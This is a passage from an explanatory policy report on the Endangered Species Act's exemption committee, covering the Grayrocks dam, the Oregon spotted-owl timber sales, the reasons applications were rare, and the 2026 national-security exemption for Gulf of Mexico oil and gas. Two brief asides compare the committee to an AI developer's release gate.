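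The National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation and Nebraska, which also wanted water for irrigation, sued the federal agencies. In October 1978 a federal court ruled in their favor and ordered construction to stop, but an appeals court put that order on hold. The two sides settled on December 4. The project would use no more than 23,250 acre-feet of water a year, release minimum amounts at certain times, replace some of the water that an irrigation district withdrew, and pay $7.5 million into a permanent trust fund to maintain the cranes' habitat.

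The settlement would take effect only if the committee granted an exemption or decided that the project didn't need one. The Interior Department also had to agree that the dam and the settlement together would satisfy the Endangered Species Act, and it did so on January 5. So the committee was considering an exemption for a project that the government already believed could comply with the law.

The staff described four options. The committee could do nothing and let the automatic exemption take effect, but then it would not set any mitigation measures of its own for the cranes. It could declare an exemption unnecessary, which would satisfy the settlement and keep section 7 in force. It could refuse an exemption because the dam, together with the settlement, was a reasonable and prudent alternative, but the staff warned that this might void the settlement. Or it could grant an exemption and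 make the settlement's terms mandatory.

Agriculture Secretary Bob Bergland had brought a written motion for the last option. Frank asked whether the conditions would apply even if the settlement fell through, and Bergland said they would. The members then voted unanimously for the exemption. Wyoming and Nebraska, which were on opposite sides of the lawsuit, shared the seventh vote. Wyoming's governor and an assistant attorney general from Nebraska both supported the exemption.

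The result was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that there were "no reasonable and prudent alternatives". If the Interior Department was right about the settlement, the parties had negotiated such an alternative. The members could make the finding only by treating the water limits and the trust fund as mitigation. The staff had noticed a similar ambiguity. Their list of alternatives included buying water and maintaining the habitat, which some people thought were properly mitigation.

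The findings therefore did little to constrain the committee in this case. Nobody at the meeting had a reason to object, because the settlement gave each side something it wanted and the exemption was the safest way to preserve the settlement. After the vote, Frank thanked the parties for making the decision "a relatively easy one".

The committee strengthened the protections by making them binding whatever happened to the settlement and by requiring the project to fund them as construction proceeded. The Congressional Research Service notes that power and water customers would ultimately pay. The developers finished the dam, so Grayrocks became the only exemption from this period that anyone used. The case is weak evidence of how the committee would handle a real conflict, because the parties had resolved theirs before the committee met.

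### The Oregon timber sales

The committee did not decide another case for 13 years. In June 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the northern spotted owl as threatened. The owl lives mainly in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the trees are valuable as timber. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land in Oregon, submitted its planned timber sales for 1991 to the Service. The Service found that 52 of the sales, about a third, would jeopardize the owl. BLM asked the committee to exempt 44 of them.

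This was the first case to go through the entire ordinary route. Notice of the application appeared in September 1991, and on October 1 the Department of the Interior's *Interior Secretary Lujan Accepts Application* (1991) announced that Secretary Manuel Lujan would let it proceed. The State Department found no treaty that would protect the owl from the sales. According to Kranz, the government scheduled a fact-finding hearing before an administrative law judge for January 8, 1992, and announced a further public hearing for February.

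Lujan's report reached the committee on April 15, well past the 140 days that the Act allows for the hearing and report, so Lujan and BLM had presumably agreed to an extension. That would not have been difficult, since BLM was part of Lujan's department. The Fish and Wildlife Service was too, so Lujan was responsible for both the bureau that wanted the sales and the service that objected to them.

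When the committee met on May 14, 1992, 29 days after receiving the report, Lujan nevertheless proposed that it reject 31 of his own bureau's 44 sales. He gave these reasons:

- 11 had reasonable and prudent alternatives;
- 12 were in the owl's critical habitat or in conservation areas under its recovery plan; and
- 8 were not regionally significant.

Two of these reasons come directly from the required findings, but the other does not, because the Act allows the committee to exempt a project that damages critical habitat. Lujan may have thought that the harm in those places made it too hard to show that the benefits clearly outweighed the alternatives, or he may have wanted to avoid the most controversial sales. The Fish and Wildlife Service had designated the critical habitat in January, four months after BLM applied.

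Eight of the 44 timber sales failed the test of regional significance, which looks like the easiest test to pass. The sales would probably have passed it as a single program, given how important logging was to western Oregon. The test had an effect only because Lujan considered the sales one at a time. What counts as a single "action" can therefore determine how strict the findings are.

The committee now had 13 sales to consider. It accepted an amendment from the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to strengthen the mitigation measures, then approved the sales five to two. The Administrator of the EPA and Oregon's member, Tom Walsh, voted against. *Assessment of the BLM Exemption Request* (Greber, 1992) contains Walsh's conclusions. One more vote against would have stopped the exemption. Walsh's vote shows that a state's member may oppose a project even if it would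 bring the state jobs.

The 13 sales were larger than average, so BLM won exemptions for 30 percent of its sales but 40 percent of the timber. *Industry Wins Round Against Owl*, a trade article, put them at 88 million board feet out of a possible 219 million (a board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick). It reported that neither the timber industry nor environmentalists were happy, and predicted that the sales would probably never happen because two court injunctions already blocked BLM.

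The findings constrained the committee more visibly here than they had at Grayrocks. Lujan relied on them to reject many of the sales, even though his own department wanted the timber. It is less clear that they determined the final vote. Environmental groups sued later that month, alleging that the decision was political and that the White House had improper contacts with committee members.

The exemption required BLM to carry out and pay for the mitigation measures as it made the sales, but the sales never took place. President Clinton took office in January 1993, and on April 19 BLM wrote to the new Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, to withdraw its exemption request. It later dropped the 13 sales from its timber program. Lawsuits under other environmental laws had already put the sales in doubt, and the committee couldn't resolve those suits because it can exempt a project only from the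 Endangered Species Act. BLM therefore still couldn't rely on being able to sell the timber, even after about eight months of notices, hearings and deliberation.

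## Why were exemptions so rarely sought?

Between 1978 and 2025 the committee received six applications, decided three and granted two exemptions. The Congressional Research Service counted the six applications in January 2017, and the committee decided no further case until 2026. Only four of the six were voluntary, because Congress itself sent the Tellico and Grayrocks dams to the committee. One of the four came from BLM, for its Oregon timber sales, and the other three applicants gave up before a vote.

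The procedure may have put people off applying, consultation may have settled most conflicts before anyone sought an exemption, or people may have found easier ways around the Act. There is some evidence for each.

### The three abandoned applications

The Pittston Company applied for an exemption after the EPA refused a permit for its Maine refinery because of the bald eagle. The National Marine Fisheries Service had concluded that the project would endanger whales too. At the time, the law gave Pittston 90 days from the refusal to seek an exemption, so the company applied while it was still appealing the refusal within the EPA. The parties suspended the exemption process to look for a compromise but didn't find one. Environmental groups sued to stop the application, arguing that it was premature until the appeal ended. The Justice Department agreed that the two procedures shouldn't run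 at the same time, and eventually the court did too, so Pittston had applied too early even though the law had seemed to require it. Congress fixed the timing problem in 1982, but the committee never decided the case.

The second applicant, the Consolidated Grain and Barge Company, wanted to build a barge dock on the Ohio River at Mound City, Illinois. The Army Corps of Engineers refused a permit because the dock would jeopardize the orange-footed pearly mussel. The landowner agreed to help pay for an exemption application, but the company wouldn't commit a similar amount. The application nevertheless passed the threshold tests, and the Interior Department scheduled a hearing in St. Louis for January 28, 1986. An administrative law judge held a preliminary conference twenty days before the hearing. The company sent nobody. A lawyer from the landowner's law firm came, but he knew little about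 the case and had no witness list. He asked for another week, and the application was withdrawn before the hearing.

Later in 1986, a consulting engineer for the Suwannee River Authority in Florida applied for an exemption to dredge Alligator Pass. The Corps had refused that permit too, mainly because manatees lived there. It isn't clear that the engineer was authorized to apply. Within two weeks, the Authority's board refused to endorse the application and asked to withdraw it. The engineer then wrote on his own stationery to ask that it continue, but after more contradictory letters the withdrawal stood.

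In these cases, no strong application failed because of the committee's strict findings. Pittston's obstacle was a badly drafted deadline, and the Florida application may never have been valid. The expense of making a case clearly mattered only at Mound City.

### Did cost and publicity deter applicants?

The Congressional Research Service thinks the cost of mitigation may deter applicants, because the obligation lasts as long as the project does, possibly forever. It also lists problems that would remain even if the procedure were simple. The wildlife services must still try to save the species, so restrictions may tighten elsewhere, and a governor responsible for the whole state might not want that trade. Other laws may block the project anyway, as they did in Oregon. Few people want to side publicly with an extinction, especially for a modest gain.

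These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly inferences about people who never applied. Publicity didn't deter everyone, since BLM asked for its exemptions during a bitter national dispute over the spotted owl.

The Defense Department's experience is better evidence that the procedure itself deterred applications. The Department had no reason to fear losing, because the committee can't refuse a national security exemption. Yet as of 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had never sought one. The Department said the provision was too cumbersome and time-consuming, given how often it acted and in how many places. An exemption applies to a particular action, so it suits a dam better than year-round training at bases across the country. It was also unclear whether the committee would still have to meet and vote when the law had already determined the result.

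### Did consultation remove most conflicts first?

An applicant needs an unfavorable biological opinion, and those are very rare. Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. They found that none had stopped a project or caused extensive changes to one. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely divergent views of section 7 consultation described in PNAS articles*, a legal commentary, gives this breakdown:

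| Type of consultation | Number | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 81,461 | 13 days |
| Formal | 6,829 | 62 days |

Only two consultations in seven years led to a finding of jeopardy, or about one in every 3,400 formal consultations (those that end in a biological opinion). Even if every agency that received such a finding from the Service had applied for an exemption, the committee would have had only about two cases. The rarity of jeopardy findings does more to explain the low number of applications than any feature of the committee's own procedure.

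Both authors worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group that campaigns for the Act. According to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*, Li said that they wanted to answer claims that consultation was "stopping projects left and right". The numbers are good evidence against the crude form of that claim, but weaker evidence that consultation costs little. A critical letter in the same journal, *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, argues in the rest of its title that the data reveal "nothing regarding their economic impacts". A count of stopped projects would miss any that survived consultation but became more expensive, and any that a company moved or never proposed because it expected trouble.

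The claim that no project changed extensively is also debatable. In December 2008, during the study period, the Service found that pumping water through two huge projects in California would jeopardize the Delta smelt, a small fish. This is presumably one of the two jeopardy findings. The pumps kept running, but the Service's alternative limited how much water they could deliver and when, and many water users considered this an extensive change.

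Li himself questioned the low number of jeopardy findings. In a statement quoted in Mongabay's *Researchers just proved that attacks on the Endangered Species Act* (2015), he asked why the Service had "virtually ceased" finding that projects threaten a species' survival. Agencies may have learned to design projects that avoid jeopardy, or, less flatteringly, the Service may have become reluctant to find it. The Service objected to 52 timber sales in Oregon alone in 1990, but to only two projects nationwide in the later period. The comparison is rough, because the Service may have reviewed many of those sales together, but the drop is large enough to justify Li's question.

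A later study, *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019), analyzed the 24,893 consultations that the other wildlife service, the National Marine Fisheries Service, recorded from 2000 to 2017. The study treated the Service's conclusions as correct and found that in 21 percent of consultations, the agency proposing the action had misjudged its effects on protected species. These roughly 5,200 disagreements suggest that consultation is more than a formality, but they don't show that the Service was right or strict enough.

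### Did people find easier ways around the Act?

The California pumps are the clearest case of people considering an exemption and choosing something else. In 2009 the National Marine Fisheries Service also found that the pumps jeopardized salmon, steelhead, sturgeon and killer whales. California was in its third year of drought. Some areas received only 10 to 18 percent of the water in their federal contracts, and unemployment there was historically high. Some people urged the governor and the President to start the exemption process. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the federal pumps, could have applied, or the state's water department could have asked the governor to apply, but neither did.

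An exemption would have been hard to win and might not have helped much. Both wildlife services had proposed alternatives, so an applicant would have had to show that these weren't reasonable and prudent. State rules on water quality often limited the pumps before the Endangered Species Act did, so removing the federal limit would not always have produced more water. Opponents of the restrictions sued instead. A district court held both biological opinions unlawful, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014.

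After the courts refused relief, Congress passed a water infrastructure act, signed on December 16, 2016, that allowed pumping above the services' limits under certain conditions. The act came more than seven years after the first calls for an exemption, while the committee's whole procedure should take less than one. But nobody had to prove the four findings required for an exemption. Supporters of the Tellico Dam had avoided the same burden with their rider in 1979.

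Congress has also given some officials standing authority to bypass the Endangered Species Act. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that the Secretary thinks would slow the building of barriers along the border. The Secretary decides alone, without a hearing or vote, and the waiver takes effect when a notice appears in the Federal Register. A border barrier project therefore has no reason to seek an exemption from the committee.

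In 2003 Congress gave the military narrower relief by barring the Interior Department from designating critical habitat on bases with a suitable plan for managing their wildlife. These bases still may not jeopardize a species, but they no longer face a separate finding that they are damaging critical habitat. The relief covers all of a base's routine activities at once, which the Defense Department had complained the exemption procedure couldn't do.

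These routes account for some of the largest conflicts, but a barge company in Illinois could not use them because they require a powerful sponsor in Congress or a project that an existing waiver covers. So the most likely explanation for the low count is that consultation produced very few eligible cases. Among those few, the people with the most influence could go to Congress, and the others had to decide whether an exemption was worth the trouble.

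### What a low count can't show

The committee granted only two exemptions in 47 years, but good design is not the only possible explanation. The count would be just as low if the Fish and Wildlife Service rarely enforced the rule, because nobody needs an exemption from a rule that doesn't stop them. It would also be low if the procedure were so burdensome that people with good cases gave up, or if Congress made the important overrides itself, since the committee's statistics don't include those. The record contains some evidence for all three explanations.

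Judging the design requires knowing how many projects the rule blocked, what happened to each, and how many went ahead by another legal route. The same is true of a release gate. An AI developer could truthfully say it had never used its override, but the reason might be that it had set the safety conditions so low that every model passed.

### The attempt to widen the exemption

Republicans in Congress have tried to make exemptions easier to get. Representative Bruce Westerman of Arkansas, who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, introduced H.R. 1897 in March 2025, and his committee approved an amended version a year later. Section 506 of the bill, the *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give applicants a second ground for an exemption.

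| | Current law | With section 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for applying | The action would cause jeopardy or damage critical habitat | The same, or the alternative needed to comply "may" impair national security or cause significant national or regional economic harm |
| Secretary's report | Covers alternatives, benefits, mitigation and committed resources | Also covers the harm to security or the economy, after advice from the National Security Council and the head of the National Economic Council |
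| Finding on alternatives | No reasonable and prudent alternative exists | The same, or the alternative may cause one of those harms |
| Other findings, mitigation and five votes | Required | Still required |

A workable alternative currently rules out an exemption, but under section 506 it would not if it were costly. This change could have mattered in Oregon, where Secretary Lujan rejected 11 timber sales because alternatives existed, and it would have given California's water users a stronger case. It probably wouldn't have won the Tellico Dam an exemption, because the committee also found that the dam's benefits didn't clearly outweigh those of the river plan, and the bill keeps that test.

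There is a reasonable argument for the change. If an alternative would save a species by closing down a region's main industry, the committee arguably ought to weigh that economic harm before ruling out an exemption. Current law lets the members consider economic effects when they compare benefits and judge the project's significance, but they still can't grant an exemption if a reasonable and prudent alternative exists. The argument against it is that "may" is a very low standard, since almost any change to a large project may cause economic harm. An agency that expects an exemption also has less reason to accept an alternative during consultation. The drafting is odd too, because the wildlife service's biological opinion would have to indicate the possible harm to security or the economy before anyone could apply on that ground, and biologists have no particular expertise in either.

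Other parts of the bill would reduce the need for exemptions. When assessing jeopardy, the wildlife services could consider only effects that "clear and substantial information" showed to be reasonably certain. Any alternatives they proposed would have to be economically feasible and cost the applicant the least. These changes would probably reduce jeopardy findings, so the committee might see few extra cases even with a wider ground for exemption.

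Speaker Mike Johnson withdrew the bill without explanation on April 22, 2026, the day the House was due to vote on it. Yachnin, Brugger and colleagues (2026) reported in *House leaders pull Endangered Species Act bill* that six Florida Republicans and some of their colleagues opposed it. They said it broadly aimed to keep species protections from blocking energy and other development, a longstanding Republican priority. The bill doesn't appear to have returned to the floor since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will then control both houses.

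### The permitting law of December 2026

A different bill succeeded. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced S. 5653, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on September 30, 2026, with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It covers energy and infrastructure permits generally. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, using an existing House bill, H.R. 2347, as the vehicle (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026). The House passed it on December 1, and the President signed it two days later (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

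Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026) summarized the changes to the Endangered Species Act in the bill as introduced, none of which concerned the committee. Holland & Knight's list of the Senate's later amendments doesn't mention it either, so the ordinary exemption procedure is apparently unchanged. Congress instead shortened the standard consultation period from 90 days to 60, let states take over some of the Fish and Wildlife Service's reviews, and removed consultation altogether for certain transport projects within existing rights-of-way. Those projects will never need an exemption because they won't be subject to a biological opinion that could block them.

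Supporters said that slow permits were holding up necessary construction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright claimed that permitting was delaying more than a trillion dollars of projects, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, although his figure wasn't specific to endangered species. Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on Westerman's committee, called the bill "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history". Conservationists disagreed. Defenders of Wildlife warned in *Take Action for Wildlife* that states lacked the resources and expertise to do the reviews, while the Environmental Policy Innovation Center argued that *BAAJA is a Net Positive for Endangered Species*.

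Opponents were still relying on Malcom and Li's numbers. In November, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution guest column *Senate permitting bill is a bad deal for Georgia and its wildlife* (2026) cited the 88,290 consultations as evidence that the Act doesn't block development. The data were more than eleven years old and didn't include the cost of delay or redesign. But the large total for stalled projects on Wright's side could overstate the Act's effect, because it doesn't show how many were stalled by a protected species.

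A change in the law may eventually send more cases to the committee. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) notes that the Senate's version limits courts' power to halt projects under several other environmental laws but not under claims about endangered species. The firm expects project opponents to rely more on those claims. If they win more often, developers will have a stronger reason to seek exemptions than they have had since 1978.

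## How did the committee exempt oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico in 2026?

On March 31, 2026, the committee exempted the entire federal oil and gas program in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. Nobody had applied for the exemption, no judge had heard evidence, and the members made none of the four findings that the ordinary process requires. They acted under section 7(j), the national security clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), nobody had ever sought or granted an exemption on that ground.

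### What section 7(j) says

Section 7(j) is a single sentence that begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter", so it prevails over the rest of the Act wherever the two conflict, but it's unclear where they do. On a narrow reading, the clause only guarantees the result, and the application, the hearing and the Secretary of the Interior's report are all still required. The Congressional Research Service leaned toward this reading in 2017, when it wrote that the committee would have to meet, receive the report and vote, even though it couldn't refuse the exemption. On a broad reading, the clause removes all the earlier steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) concludes that the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

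Under section 7(j), the committee "shall grant an exemption" if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The committee does not have to find that the exemption is in the public interest, so a member who thinks the Secretary is mistaken has no obvious legal basis for voting no.

The exemption can cover "any agency action", regardless of its size or whether it is a military project. The clause could therefore apply to a dam or a timber sale as well as a missile range.

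The exemption depends on one official, the Secretary of Defense, finding that national security makes it "necessary". The Secretary isn't a member of the committee and has no responsibility for wildlife. The regulation in the eCFR adds that the finding must be in writing, but neither it nor the Act defines national security or requires particular evidence. The Secretary doesn't have to consider alternatives or weigh the harm to a species. The threat doesn't have to be clear and immediate either, although President Carter had asked for that requirement in 1978.

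Section 7(p), the disaster route, has never been used by a president. It is much narrower because it covers only the rebuilding of public facilities, but its procedure is also unclear. Kranz notes that the President makes the determinations that normally belong to the Secretary and the committee, yet the committee "shall accept" them, which suggests it still has to meet. In both clauses, Congress gave the committee a formal role but no real decision to make.

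### The 2025 biological opinion

The Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) run the Gulf program. They consulted both wildlife services about the whole program at once. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded in 2018, and confirmed in 2025, that the program was unlikely to jeopardize the species it handles, including manatees and nesting sea turtles.

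The National Marine Fisheries Service, by contrast, concluded in its biological opinion of May 20, 2025, that the oil and gas industry's vessels were likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale by striking it. The Service had estimated in 2022 that only 51 Rice's whales remained. The opinion covered about 95 million acres and every stage of the business, from lease sales to the removal of old platforms. As the Act requires, the Service offered a reasonable and prudent alternative, a set of steps to avoid vessel strikes. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that companies had so far followed the alternative and the opinion's other protective measures.

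The ordinary exemption process was effectively unavailable, because it would have been hard to call this alternative unreasonable while the industry was operating under it. BOEM and BSEE's 90 days to apply had also run out in August 2025.

The opinion replaced a 2020 version that a federal court in Maryland had vacated, or canceled, in August 2024. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision For Oil And Gas*, the court thought the Service had underestimated the risk of oil spills and had designed an alternative that addressed only two of the dangers to the whale. The court postponed the effect of its ruling until December 2024, and then until May 21, 2025, to give the Service time to write a new opinion, which it finished on May 20.

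New lawsuits began within hours. Environmental groups argued in Maryland that the new opinion was still too weak, while plaintiffs in Louisiana argued that it was too strict. On January 23, 2026, the Louisiana court ruled that parts of the opinion protected the whale too much. The court sent the opinion back to the Service for more work but left it in force.

### From the energy emergency to the vote

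On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly to consider exemption requests. He also told it to identify ways the Endangered Species Act was obstructing energy infrastructure. In March 2025 he asked for similar treatment of timber projects. The committee still didn't meet, Kranz explains, because it had no applications to consider.

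On January 26, 2026, three days after the Louisiana ruling, the Interior Department told the Defense Department that lawsuits were threatening Gulf oil production. Defense officials then gathered information from the Department of Energy, the military's fuel suppliers, the two wildlife services, and BOEM and BSEE. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed a 13-page finding on March 13. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, sent the finding to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and asked him to convene the committee as soon as practicable (Department of War, 2026).

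Burgum's department therefore raised the problem and ran the program that would benefit, and Burgum chaired the committee that granted the exemption. Secretary Lujan had a similar conflict of interest over the Oregon timber sales in 1992, but he had to go through a hearing and a written report.

Interior filed a public notice of the meeting at 6:15 p.m. on Friday, March 13, and the Federal Register published it the following Monday. The *Endangered Species Committee Meeting Announcement* (2026) gives the subject as an exemption for Gulf oil and gas activities, but it names no applicant or species and doesn't mention section 7(j) or Hegseth's finding. The public could watch the meeting on a livestream. The government didn't confirm that it was using the national security route until March 25, six days before the vote, when it filed papers opposing a lawsuit to stop the meeting.

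All six federal members voted for the exemption. According to a letter from senators, published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), the meeting opened with a reminder that the committee "shall grant" it. The seventh seat, for a state member, was empty. The President normally appoints that member after receiving an application, but there was no application, so there was no deadline for an appointment. A state member's knowledge could have helped, since the committee acknowledged that the program operates partly in state waters and on state land. But five votes are enough to grant an exemption, and the law already required the committee to grant this one.

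### What the exemption covers

The committee published its decision in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). BOEM and BSEE no longer have to consult the wildlife services about the program or ensure that it doesn't jeopardize protected species. Companies no longer violate the Act if the exempted activities harm or kill protected animals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the whales.

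The exemption applies to every existing lease in the area and to new ones issued through about 2029. It lasts as long as the exempted activities do, and the biological opinion assumed that a lease could remain active for 40 years, so a lease issued in 2029 could stay exempt until about 2069. The committee had exempted individual timber sales in Oregon, but in the Gulf it treated decades of drilling by many companies as one "agency action". It could do so because BOEM and BSEE had consulted on the whole program at once to avoid thousands of separate reviews.

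The decision would be difficult to revisit because the ordinary rules allow that only for an overlooked species. The Rice's whale was the main concern of the 2025 opinion, so even evidence that the program was wiping it out would not be enough to reopen the decision. In June 2026, the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the biological opinion as moot because of the exemption. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reported in November that the exemption remained in effect.

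### Did the committee require mitigation measures?

The committee added no mitigation measures, but it ordered some existing protections to continue. It reasoned that the Act requires the "exemption applicant" to pay for mitigation, and there was no applicant. The members also argued that even if the requirement applied, the program already satisfied it. They defined the exempted action to include "avoidance or minimization measures" described in the wildlife services' documents, and said that these "shall continue to be implemented under this Order".

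It isn't clear whether the measures that survive the exemption include the steps to avoid hitting whales. In one passage, the committee refers to measures in the action that the National Marine Fisheries Service analyzed, meaning the program as BOEM and BSEE proposed it. The Fisheries Service added the whale steps later, in its reasonable and prudent alternative, after deciding that the proposal would cause jeopardy. The Congressional Research Service describes the surviving measures as those that BOEM and BSEE had required before the consultation, which would also exclude the alternative. But the committee's summary refers more loosely to measures described in the biological opinion, which contains the alternative.

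Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, a note from the law program where Kranz works, assumes the whale protections are included, but asks how anyone could enforce them under the Endangered Species Act when the program is exempt from the relevant duties. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* suggests companies may be able to ask for a review of the species conditions in their existing permits. Some in the industry evidently think the order binds them, since oil and gas interests are asking an appeals court to decide whether the committee can require mitigation at all. Argument is set for January 6, 2027, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026).

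The committee's position is somewhat awkward because it took the benefits of the ordinary exemption route without the conditions. It granted the exemption under section 7(h), which contains the ordinary requirements for findings and mitigation, and relied on another part of section 7 to protect companies that harm wildlife. But it also concluded that "any other provision" meant every other provision in the Act, and therefore that none of the ordinary requirements applied.

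### The administration's case

Hegseth first argues that oil and gas operations in the Gulf depend on the biological opinions, which protect the government and the companies from liability when approved operations harm protected species. If a court vacated them, BOEM and BSEE would have to stop approving activities or review each one separately, and they receive about 6,000 applications a year. Companies would have to abandon operations or risk penalties. Even urgent repairs to wells and pipelines might have to wait for approval.

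The Gulf's federal waters produce about two million barrels of oil a day, or 15 percent of the country's crude. The finding includes government forecasts of what would happen to prices in 2027 if that production were disrupted:

| Product | Increase above the baseline forecast |
|---|---|
| Brent crude (an international benchmark) | 19–24% |
| Gasoline | 16–21% |
| Diesel | 16–21% |
| Jet fuel | 28–37% |

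Other supplies would replace only part of the loss. According to the finding's estimates, Canada and Mexico could together provide another 125,000 barrels a day, and pipeline capacity would limit withdrawals from the country's emergency reserve to about 625,000. Seven Gulf refineries supply fuel to 85 military bases, and some make specialized jet fuels that would be hard to get elsewhere. Higher prices would also bring more money to Russia and Iran. Hegseth added that the war with Iran had already disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so the country could not tolerate another threat to its supply.

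He saw no need to wait for a court to stop production, because by then the harm would have begun. He gave two other grounds for the exemption and said each was sufficient by itself. The first was that courts could order remedies that, even without a shutdown, would occupy officials and lead to stricter rules. The second was that the uncertainty was starting to discourage investment. He thought the whales and other species would lose little because the program's existing protections would continue.

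### The critics' case

Critics mainly objected that no emergency existed. Earthjustice, a legal organization representing environmental groups, argued in its complaint that Hegseth had shown no irreconcilable conflict between protecting species and producing oil, and had pointed only to a possible future court ruling. Devorah Ancel, a Sierra Club lawyer quoted by Earthjustice, said that the Act's protections "do not disrupt oil production in the Gulf".

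Some critics thought national security was a pretext. Todd Steiner of the Turtle Island Restoration Network accused the administration of "using war with Iran as cover" for an attack on whales and sea turtles. On this view, the government wanted to help the oil industry and invoked national security because it couldn't meet the ordinary requirements.

The critics also objected to the procedure. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, sued before the meeting. According to Kranz, it argued that the committee can't act without an application, that an available alternative rules out an exemption, and that a livestream doesn't make a meeting open to the public. The group's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on the day of the vote, also challenged the finding as irrational.

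### Was the exemption necessary?

Both sides accept that nothing had stopped production, but they disagree about whether a possible shutdown made an exemption necessary in March 2026. The administration's best evidence is the 2024 ruling, because the old biological opinion came within a day of lapsing without a replacement. But the judge twice postponed the ruling's effect, which suggests that a shutdown was unlikely. The Louisiana court didn't halt anything either. According to a footnote in the finding, a short interruption would raise prices less and they would recover sooner, so the forecasts in the table describe a severe case rather than the likely one.

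A narrower exemption, such as one that would take effect only if a court vacated the opinion, might have dealt with that case. Hegseth explained why he didn't want to wait for a ruling, but he didn't discuss this option. The Act doesn't require him to, but it is hard to judge whether a sweeping exemption is "necessary" without asking whether a narrower one would work.

His other two grounds are weaker reasons for an emergency power. Almost any lawsuit takes up officials' time and creates uncertainty, so these grounds could justify exempting any important program that someone challenges in court. There was also little evidence that investors were already retreating. Harvard EELP found that the claim about disrupted planning relied on one trade article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

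The charge that the war with Iran was a pretext is harder to assess. The finding mentions the fighting only once, as an example of unstable supply, and would read much the same without it. That is some evidence against the charge, but it also means that the administration's reasons had little to do with a new military emergency. The litigation was more than five years old, and the President had been calling for exemptions since his first day in office.

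### How did the procedure differ from 1992?

The Oregon timber sales are the best comparison, because they are the only case that went through the whole ordinary route.

| | Oregon timber sales, 1991–92 | Gulf oil and gas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First published notice to vote | 232 days | 15 days |
| Notices before the vote | At least five | One |
| Application | From the Bureau of Land Management | None |
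| Evidence hearing | Before an administrative law judge | None |
| Secretary of the Interior's report | Available to the public before the vote | None |
| Basis for the exemption | The committee's own findings | The Secretary of Defense's finding |
| Scope | 13 of the 44 sales requested | The whole program |
| Vote | 5 to 2 | 6 to 0 |
| Mitigation | Committee set measures and strengthened them at the meeting | None added; some existing measures continue |

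The 217 days that the committee saved would have gone mostly to collecting and testing evidence. A hearing might at least have exposed an error in the finding. According to the finding, imports and the emergency reserve could together provide at most 625,000 barrels a day, less than a third of the Gulf's output. But its estimates for the two sources add up to 750,000, which is more than a third. The mistake doesn't undermine the argument that most of the oil would be hard to replace, but an opposing lawyer would probably have noticed it and might have asked harder questions about how likely a shutdown was.

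The committee kept some visible parts of the ordinary procedure by meeting in public, voting, and publishing a decision with six signatures. These steps are supposed to make officials answer for letting a species go extinct, but the six people who voted had no lawful choice, and the person who made the choice wasn't on the committee. A third dissent would have blocked the timber exemption in 1992, but a member who dissented in 2026 could only have done so in protest.

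Future Secretaries of Defense could use the clause in the same way. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it might be applied to oil production in other regions, to fishing, or to water projects if the government treats water supply as a security concern. An executive order in August 2025 had already raised the possibility of using it for the commercial space industry. Under section 7(j), the Californians who wanted an exemption for their water pumps in 2009 would have needed to persuade only the Secretary of Defense. A release gate with a similar exception would have the same weakness, because a developer that couldn't meet the strict procedure's conditions would have every reason to describe its model as a matter of national security.

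## Can a court undo an exemption?

An appeals court has the power to undo an exemption, but no court has ever done so. Nobody challenged the Grayrocks exemption. Environmental groups challenged the one for the Oregon timber sales, but BLM gave up the sales before the judges decided whether the exemption was lawful. In November 2026, a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed three lawsuits against the Gulf exemption because the environmental groups had sued in the wrong kind of court. The only direct challenge still moving forward in December came from oil and gas interests, who object to conditions on the exemption.

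### What section 7(n) allows

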